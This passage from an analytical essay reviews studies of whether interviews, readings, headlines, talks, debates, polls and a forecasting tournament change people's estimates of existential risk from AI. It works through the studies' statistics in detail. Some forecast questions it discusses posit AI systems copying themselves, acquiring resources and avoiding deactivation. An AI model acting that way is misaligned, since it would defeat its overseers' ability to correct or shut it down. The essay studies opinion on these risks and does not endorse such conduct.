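Field's experiment, which also grew out of Gates's project, did have a comparison group. Field used the language model Claude to extract the objections from 42 of the interviews, and turned the main ones into the survey's nine opinion statements. Experts rated their agreement with each statement, spent less than five minutes reading a randomly assigned passage, and then rated the statements again.

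Three of the four passages were warnings. One came from Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a short summary of the alignment problem. Another came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which tells a vivid story about the near future. The third came from computer scientist Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about technologies other than AI. The neutral passage was a WIRED news article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, and it mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

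Of the 111 people in the survey, 87 continued past the reading. Afterwards they were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say technical researchers should be concerned about them, but the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. The dramatic scenario and the news article had similar effects. Readers rated Russell's passage the most convincing, but it didn't measurably change their opinions either.

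Some readers clearly thought hard about the passage. One complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph, and added that by the same logic, Moore's law would eventually shrink transistors below the size physics allows. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, this is the central route producing unfavourable thoughts.

Field takes the result as a sign that experts have coherent worldviews and may defend them. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to support it. With 87 people in four groups, each group had about 22. Assume that the change in a person's rating typically varies by about 0.75 points, which is a guess. The chance error in the difference between two groups is then

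0.75 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.23 points

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 2.8 times that error, or 0.6 points here. For an effect that large, a warning would have to move about six in ten readers a whole step further than the news article did. Hardly anyone would expect that from five minutes of reading, so Field's result makes a large effect unlikely but leaves a small one possible.

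### How both results could be true

Imagine 100 researchers who hear the arguments. Thirty of them move one step towards concern on Field's scale, 20 move one step away from it, and 50 stay put. If Gates asks whether their beliefs have changed, 50% will say yes. The average rating moves by only

(30 − 20) / 100 = 0.1 points

which Field's experiment would almost certainly miss. So the same change could look like a striking success in one study and like nothing at all in the other. Gates's question picks up movement in any direction and of any size that people notice, while an average shows only what is left after opposite movements cancel.

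There are also good reasons to expect a conversation to have more effect than a text. Gates's interviews were around ten times as long as Field's reading. An interviewer can also answer each person's objections, which a text can't do. If someone told Gates that people would simply switch the AI off, for example, Gates could bring up the memo story. Gates believes that changing minds takes effort tailored to the individual, particularly with established researchers, who have to fit a new idea into many existing beliefs.

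Gates also compares the interviews to therapy, because in both the relationship between two people affects how open they are, however persuasive the arguments. The interviewer's friendliness, knowledge of the technical arguments and Stanford post probably all helped. A researcher who trusts the interviewer may consider a strange idea more fairly than they would on paper, or may just defer. People reported lasting effects, which is slightly better evidence that they considered the ideas fairly, since opinions adopted from a likeable speaker should fade sooner, but these effects are self-reported.

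Timing may also matter. Gates talked to people before ChatGPT was released, and 41% of them had heard of AI alignment. Field ran the experiment after the release, and about two thirds of that sample knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The samples are not comparable, partly because Field's included several safety researchers, but the arguments were probably less new to Field's readers, so they would have had less to learn from another passage.

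Researchers could separate some of these explanations by randomly assigning people to read or discuss the same arguments for either five minutes or an hour. If an hour of reading worked as well as an hour of talking, the effect would come from the time spent. Asking everyone for a p(doom) beforehand and again six months later would also show whether their estimates rise or fall.

### Which texts researchers are willing to take seriously

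Field may have given readers the wrong texts. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns had 28 machine learning researchers rate introductions to AI safety by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them. The researchers preferred material aimed at people like themselves, which was usually by other machine learning researchers and more technical than philosophical. Their favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They gave the lowest ratings to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the risk that AI systems seek power. Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the best received of Field's four passages, was rated around the middle.

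This is useful advice for anyone choosing a reading list, but the sample was only 28 people, and the pieces differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Steinhardt argues mainly that larger AI systems can behave in surprising new ways, while Carlsmith argues for the possibility of an existential catastrophe. Researchers may have preferred Steinhardt's technical piece partly because its conclusion was easier to accept. The ratings for Russell's passage in Field's experiment also suggest that people can like a text without changing their minds, since they often enjoy reading what they already believe.

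### Hundreds more calls

Arkose, a small nonprofit that tried to bring experienced machine learning professionals into safety research, held one-on-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Only 52% of participants gave feedback, which they did immediately after the call. Arkose reports that 78% of these respondents said their first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. If the call made no difference to the others, the share among all participants would be about 41% (0.52 × 78%). If it helped all of them, the share would be about 89%.

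These calls are an even weaker test of whether beliefs change than Gates's interviews. Of the 311 people, 179 came from emails to authors at leading machine learning conferences, whom Arkose had first filtered for those most likely to benefit. Many could already have had a high p(doom) and needed only practical advice on where to start. Outsiders can also check whether someone has become more involved, which they can't do for a lasting change in beliefs. An organisation with more suitable researchers than it has time to call could choose at random whom to call, then count a year later how many of those called and not called had published work on safety.

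Arkose has since closed for lack of funding. Funders gave it little explanation, but Arkose guessed they might fear that clumsy outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety. Anyone put off this way would have had little reason to stay and fill in the feedback form.

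## How the public forms its views, and what information and discussion do to them

Few people outside AI will spend an hour discussing existential risk with someone like Gates. Most learn about it from headlines, films and friends. They still give pollsters an opinion, and most Americans now say they are worried.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of several predictions about AI was to "come true at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely", or 53% combined (the figures are rounded).

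More polls followed in September and October 2026, after warnings such as Coxon's resignation put the subject in the news. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 people that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. About half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported days later that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow AI development rather than stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

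Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question about human survival. The table compares it with the Yahoo and Politico questions and with one that YouGov asked 20,810 adults in April 2023. Quotation marks show the pollster's exact words.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Strongest answer | Milder worried answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very concerned | 27% somewhat concerned |
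| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" | 20% very likely | 34% somewhat likely |
| Public First, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain | 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 35% somewhat concerned |

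These figures don't form a trend, because the questions differ too much. Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to answer yes to. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can consistently be very concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival, but would contradict themselves by calling the destruction of humanity likely.

In the other three polls, between 17% and 20% chose the strongest answer, even though that answer meant something different in each poll. Many who chose it in the Politico poll may have been alarmed and picked whichever option sounded most alarmed. That seems more plausible than the literal reading, which implies that one American in six has a p(doom) of perhaps 90% or more.

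The public's percentage estimates are also unstable. In a US survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Karger's team asked members of the public nearly the same question and got an initial median estimate of 2%.

### When nobody mentions AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more public awareness of such risks, asks people to list three events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". An answer of "robots" or "computers" counts as AI, but "technology" does not.

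In the first round in December 2022, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, according to Rethink Priorities. By April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the US figure had risen to 12.3%. (The Existential Risk Observatory calls this 178% growth, but it is 78%.) In later US rounds it was 24% and then 34%. The samples are small, with 300 people in the 24% round, and come from the paid survey site Prolific, so each figure could easily be off by five points. An error of that size is still far too small to explain a rise from 7% to 34%.

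Even at the start, far more people expressed concern when pollsters asked about AI directly. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Three months earlier, only about one in eight Americans had named AI unprompted.

Some of that gap arises because respondents could list only three threats. A person who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity may leave it off because nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic all seem more likely. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults an open-ended question in the summer of 2024, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, seemed the most likely to name AI, perhaps only because fewer of them listed climate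 change, which left more room for other answers.

But running out of places on the list doesn't explain why people would leave out something they think will probably happen. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the chances of extinction from different causes can't add up to more than 100%, and anyone who gives AI more than a 50% chance must consider it the most likely cause. If the 53% in the Yahoo poll took "likely" to mean a chance above 50% and were thinking of the next 100 years, about half of Americans should put AI first on their list. Even the Observatory's highest figure for people who put AI in any of the three places is well below that. Some of the 53% may have been thinking of a more distant future, and others may have taken "destroy humanity" to mean ruining what makes people human.

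Offering AI as an option also changes the answers. When YouGov gave British people a list of possible causes in 2023, 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted in Rethink Priorities' survey. Fewer people chose climate change from the list (38%) than named it in the open question (58%), partly because people gave fewer answers when choosing from the list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly. A pollster could test the second explanation by telling a random half of respondents that many people name unusual causes, such as robots or aliens, and checking whether that half names AI more often than the other.

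### Agreeing without having thought about it

The Yahoo poll contains some signs that people hold these opinions lightly. Between 53% and 64% of respondents called each of five predictions likely, including that AI would help cure cancer and that it would destroy humanity. Of the respondents, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% that it would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore". At least 24% must have said both, since 61 + 63 − 100 = 24. The two beliefs are compatible, because people fail to control plenty of things that are less intelligent than they are, but it seems unlikely that a quarter of the country reached both by reflection.

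Similarly, 53% said AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 47% expected it to have a mostly negative effect on humanity. So at least 6% said AI would probably destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with most statements, would produce results like these. So would people answering with whatever comes to mind, since a prediction about cancer and a prediction about losing control bring up different thoughts. The format may have added to the problem, because the results for the five predictions include no "not sure" answers. Many people chose that option on other questions in the same Yahoo/YouGov poll, including 49% when asked how much money had helped two baseball teams reach the World Series. Probably at least as many are unsure about the end of humanity.

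It can be reasonable for people to pay little attention to AI risk. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that most voters have little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never decides an election. An ordinary person has even less influence over whether AI ends humanity. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on humanity, and said he didn't know how things would turn out and "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

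In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), staff of communications and policy groups tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised participants least. Messages about job losses, strained relationships and mental health worked better. The staff suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to picture, and don't see what extinction has to do with their own lives. These results concern what motivates people, who could still give a high p(doom). But in Petty and Cacioppo's terms, people who don't see how a subject concerns them have little motivation to examine the arguments, so their answers should be fairly easy to change.

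### What headlines change

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In three experiments in 2024, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to see either no headlines or five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, on a single topic: existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. ChatGPT rewrote these texts from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

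The existential headlines raised people's ratings of whether AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of that size would result if about one reader in four moved up a single step and nobody else moved. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31. That rise was smaller relative to the scale, at about 3% of its range compared with 6% for the 0.25, and it was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and chance alone would make three or four look significant even if all were false.

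The only sign that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, a difference that just missed significance after the correction. The third experiment was larger and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. As far as a single reading can show, the headlines made some people slightly more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Years of coverage about extinction might still affect which harms politicians address.

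These results are weaker evidence about p(doom) than they seem. The 0.28 and 0.25 come from a question in which people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. A person who thinks AI could kill everyone but almost certainly won't has no clear way to answer that. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added a separate question about how likely each outcome was within ten years. Their article reports how the existential headlines affected answers to the new question about immediate harms, but doesn't report the effect on answers about existential ones.

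### What a whole article or video changes

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific and divided them into ten groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video about existential risk from AI, and answered the same questions before and after. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. An average of 40% of participants either added AI to their list of three likely causes of extinction or moved it higher on the list.

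The 40% is hard to interpret because the Observatory had no control group. Participants estimated the chance of extinction from AI before they read anything, so even those who ignored the article had seen AI mentioned as a possible cause by the time they wrote their second list. People who had just read about AI could also guess what the researchers hoped to find. Another group of 50 who read about, say, volcanoes would have shown how much of the change came from the questions alone.

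A follow-up in April 2023 tested seven more items on 350 Americans. The average estimate rose by 11 percentage points among people who read a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague and co-author, who wants governments to shut down advanced AI development. It rose by about 4 points among those who read another *Time* article, by Roman Yampolskiy and Otto Barten, which placed that article near the bottom of the items tested. Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory, which published the results.

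The study concludes that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the sources that were most effective at getting people to list AI, such as *The Economist* and CNN, while trust in Fox News averaged about 58%. But the Fox News video raised the average estimate by about 8 points, as much as *The Economist* did.

With 50 people per group, luck could explain most of these differences. Suppose the changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess. The chance error in each group's average is then

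15 / √50 ≈ 2.1 points

Even if all seven items worked equally well, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by nearly 6 points by chance, and the actual gap was 7. In several groups the median moved much less than the mean, so a few people with very large changes may have produced much of the rise.

It is also unclear which part of an item persuades people. One reader of the first study noted that a CNN video featuring Stephen Hawking had done especially well, and attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that most of the video was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well.

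The Observatory didn't check how long the effects lasted, but it mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that applied here, the average would settle at about 17%.

### Judging extinction worse without judging it likelier

Attention can also change how bad people think extinction would be. The best-known evidence comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, which covers human extinction from any cause. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone.

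Almost everyone ranks these outcomes in the same order, but people disagree about which step down is bigger. Parfit thought the loss of the last survivors was by far the greater step, because it also destroys every future generation. When Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked the question plainly, only about 23% of participants agreed with him. Most thought the first step was bigger, presumably because they were thinking about the number of people who would die.

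Another group got the same question but was also asked to consider the long-term consequences. They were reminded that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. About half of this group judged extinction uniquely bad. In another version, where participants were told that any survivors would go on to build a far better world, about 77% did.

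Nobody in these groups learned anything about how probable extinction was. One way to keep the two judgements apart is to write

expected loss = probability × badness

Someone whose p(doom) is 5% may come to think extinction would be ten times as bad as they had assumed. Their p(doom) is still 5%, but the expected loss is now ten times as large, so they may reasonably want governments to spend far more on prevention. Someone who reads only that AI safety research is going badly might raise their p(doom) without changing their view of how bad extinction would be.

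Many poll questions combine how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Concern about extinction, or support for making its prevention a priority, can rise because extinction seems likelier or because it seems worse. Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood and impact separately, and found that people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate harms. One would expect this if people were rating how serious each headline sounded, but not if they had pictured the death of all humanity alongside a biased hiring decision.

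### An evening with one speaker, and an evening with four

A live discussion should allow more thought than a headline. At Harvard in March 2026, Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes, had a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised objections, and then took audience questions for 13 minutes. Of the 89 people whose before-and-after answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 gave a higher probability of extinction or disempowerment afterwards, 6 gave a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose only from about 50% to 57%. The change in the median looks larger because the median can move a whole range when a few people near the middle cross a boundary.

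The Harvard audience's average estimate rose by about as many percentage points as that of the Observatory's participants did after a single article or video, but the rise was smaller in odds. If we treat each average as one person's estimate, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.3 for the Harvard audience and 1.6 for the Observatory's participants. The Harvard audience had come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 82% of them already knew at least a moderate amount about the subject, so they probably had less to learn.

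People also became more confident, especially those who had known little. Their average confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had gained clarity. That is possible, but a persuasive speaker would also raise people's confidence whether or not the arguments were sound, and an hour seems a short time to become much surer about the fate of humanity.

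The difference between newcomers and experts may also be exaggerated, because Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had known beforehand only after the event. Someone whose mind had just changed might conclude that they hadn't known much, and someone who had heard nothing new might feel like an expert. That would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are. Asking in the first survey would have avoided this.

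By contrast, slightly fewer people in the audience agreed that AI is an existential threat after a debate with speakers on both sides. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The share of the audience siding with Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards.

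Many people could have changed their minds even though the total moved only three points, because switches in opposite directions cancel out, as they could have in Field's experiment. The totals also can't show whether someone went from 90% certain to 60%. The motion is vague enough that a person could vote yes with a p(doom) of 2%. The side that gains votes wins, so a keen supporter of one side has a reason to vote for the other at the start.

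One strong speaker may well shift an audience's views while the effects of two balanced sides offset each other, but the two events also took place almost three years apart, with different questions and different audiences. A university could test this explanation by randomly assigning half of an audience to hear Soares with a moderator and the other half to hear him debate someone like Mitchell. If a specialist's objections matter, the second group's views should shift less on average, though individuals in it might change their views just as much.

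### What a deliberative poll could add

The people in both audiences had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to avoid this kind of self-selection. Organisers recruit and survey a random sample of the public. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree, then answer the same survey again. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a forum with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants discussed how AI chatbots should behave, including what sources chatbots should draw on and how human they should seem, so we can't learn from the forum how deliberation affects p(doom).

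The same method would suit existential risk well, with a few additions. Organisers would need to ask how likely the outcome is within a stated period and, separately, how bad it would be. They would also need to survey a second random sample that did not deliberate, to measure how much opinion had shifted because of the news. Surveying both groups again six months later would show whether the effects last.

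The briefing materials would be the hardest part. On climate change, organisers can start from a scientific consensus, but experts' estimates of existential risk from AI range from nearly 0% to 99%. Giving each side equal space might suggest to participants that the risk is near 50%. Organisers could check for this by giving some groups a briefing without probabilities.

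## What months of structured argument between experts change

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022, whereas a deliberative poll usually lasts a weekend. The tournament rewarded participants for improving one another's forecasts, but when it ended, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk from AI. The organisers then gathered 22 people who disagreed even more strongly and spent another two months trying to find out why.

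### Four months of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included well-published AI researchers, but also graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and people who study existential risk in general.

Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up of either experts or superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read what another team had written.

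Most forecasting contests reward accuracy once the outcome is known, which doesn't work for a question about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had suggested also scoring forecasters against other people's judgements. Tournament participants therefore gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They also had an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. But someone who understood the other side perfectly could earn these rewards without changing their own mind.

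Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The median AI expert put the odds of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. The tournament's often-quoted figures of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters are for human extinction from any cause, as Karger's interview with 80,000 Hours makes clear.

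Karger and colleagues report that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. Yet the two groups often agreed about the near future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, and the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

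Some readers and participants thought the arguments never got a fair hearing. Damien Laird, a participant, saw fewer comments and messages as the months went by. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had forgotten smart people still thought AI was mostly hype, so he was unprepared to argue with them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubted that anyone could take in the case for AI risk in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions.

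### Two more months with 22 people

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a follow-up partly to test these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. It ran through April and May 2023 and covered only AI.

The organisers chose 11 sceptics from people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected all of them to put the chance above 10%. The organisers found this second group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

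The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and they tried to summarise each other's positions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

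The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. If AI systems took permanent control but left billions of people alive and prosperous, that wouldn't count.

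| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start: median (mean) | End: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% (0.54%) | 0.12% (0.46%) |
| Concerned | 25% (28.4%) | 20% (23.8%) |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. Measured in odds, the concerned group's median fell from about 330 times the sceptics' median to about 210 times. Almost all of the movement in percentage points came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

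Even this overstates the arguments' effect. GPT-4 had come out two weeks before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited this kind of response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover that people survive, which lowered their estimate without making the future look much better. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and the sixth gave no reason.

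News and reflection are hard to separate, though. One of the three who mentioned policy went from 21% to 18% after "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which their original estimate had left out. The news may have prompted the thought, but the person could have had it at any time. There was no similar group who followed the news but skipped the debate, so we can't tell how much of the five-point fall would have happened anyway.

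### Measuring a crux

The organisers also wanted to know what could change people's minds later. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that would either happen or not by 2030. They turned the most promising into 33 questions meant to take about ten minutes each to forecast, and four meant to take about an hour each.

For each event, a participant gave the chance that it would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. Together with the participant's current estimate, these determine what the participant should believe if the event doesn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues use an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. Her estimate if it doesn't, x,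 has to satisfy

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × x = 20%

so x is 15.7%. If it were anything else, Alice's beliefs would contradict one another.

The value of information is how much uncertainty Alice can expect to lose by learning whether the event happened. A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. Alice starts at H(20%) = 0.5004. After learning the answer, she will on average be at

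0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%) = 0.4900

Alice can expect her uncertainty to fall by 0.0104, or 2.1%. Knowing the answer for certain would reduce it by 100%. An event that would shock her but almost certainly won't happen scores low on this measure, because she will probably learn only that it didn't happen.

The value of discrimination measures how much an event is expected to narrow the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael. In their example, the event is that METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group finds by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

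| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If testers don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts of what testers will find into a compromise of about 22%. The expected gap is then

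0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

which is about one point smaller than today's. (They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the reduction is 5.35%, and then apply that percentage to the original gap to get 21.48 points.)

Yael doesn't expect to end up any closer to Blake. If we use her 31.5% in place of the compromise, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. It has to stay about the same, because a consistent person can't expect their own estimate to fall, and Blake's barely moves. If we use Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The expected narrowing therefore comes from the chance that Blake is right about what testers will find, in which case Yael will probably be reassured.

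### Which events would matter most

The METR question was the best of the questions due by 2030 at narrowing disagreement. One of its two versions, ten-minute or one-hour, was the most effective question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For the typical pair, it would close only about 5% of the gap.

If testers found the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which would still leave a very large gap between the two sides. That sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The gap is more likely to narrow if 2030 arrives without the finding and the concerned side becomes slightly less worried.

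The questions that one side would learn the most from were nearly useless to the other. The table shows the share of the median participant's uncertainty that each answer would remove.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers declare war on each other and stay at war for a year | 2.04% | Under 0.01% |
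| METR or a similar group finds the abilities described above | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each side would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. That could be deference, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely took such a change as a sign of strong new evidence. Either way, the groups disagreed about whose judgement was worth following. The answer to the question about safety researchers would probably push the typical pair further apart, since both thought the researchers would probably stay worried. A concerned participant called Riley would drop from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't.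 A sceptic called Claire would stay at 0.0000001% in both cases.

Some popular topics of debate had no value for the median person on either side, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Much faster growth did matter to the concerned side, but people disagreed about what it would mean. Ten of the 22 participants said that a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerously powerful AI existed.

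Individual questions did somewhat better. Learning the answer to the question most informative to each participant would remove a median of 5.3% of uncertainty among the concerned participants and 9.5% among the sceptics. Several answers together might remove more, but nobody gave forecasts for combinations.

These numbers may be unreliable. Participants answered one question twice, first in about ten minutes and later in about an hour. The question was how likely they would consider a catastrophe if, by 2030, AI systems had killed people in two incidents, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median answer was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one, compared with a starting median of 25%. So with more time to think, the group treated the incidents as a reason to lower its forecast instead of raising it, perhaps because participants considered how governments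 would react. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Many concerned participants said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some of them later lowered those estimates because politicians had begun to pay attention. With only 11 people on each side, chance could also explain much of the ranking of the questions.

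### What they disagreed about underneath

The sceptics, like the concerned group, expected AI to become very capable. They gave a median chance of 90% that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median year for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

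Sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. AI might still fail at a small number of important tasks, as self-driving cars did for years. It might need robots to gain power over the physical world, and sceptics expected good robots to take longer than good software. Society might also choose not to deploy it widely. Sceptics gave a median chance of 20.4% that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned.

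At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in human well-being, whether from misuse of AI, accidents or AI systems with the wrong goals.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
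| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Within the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because the median person can differ from row to row.)

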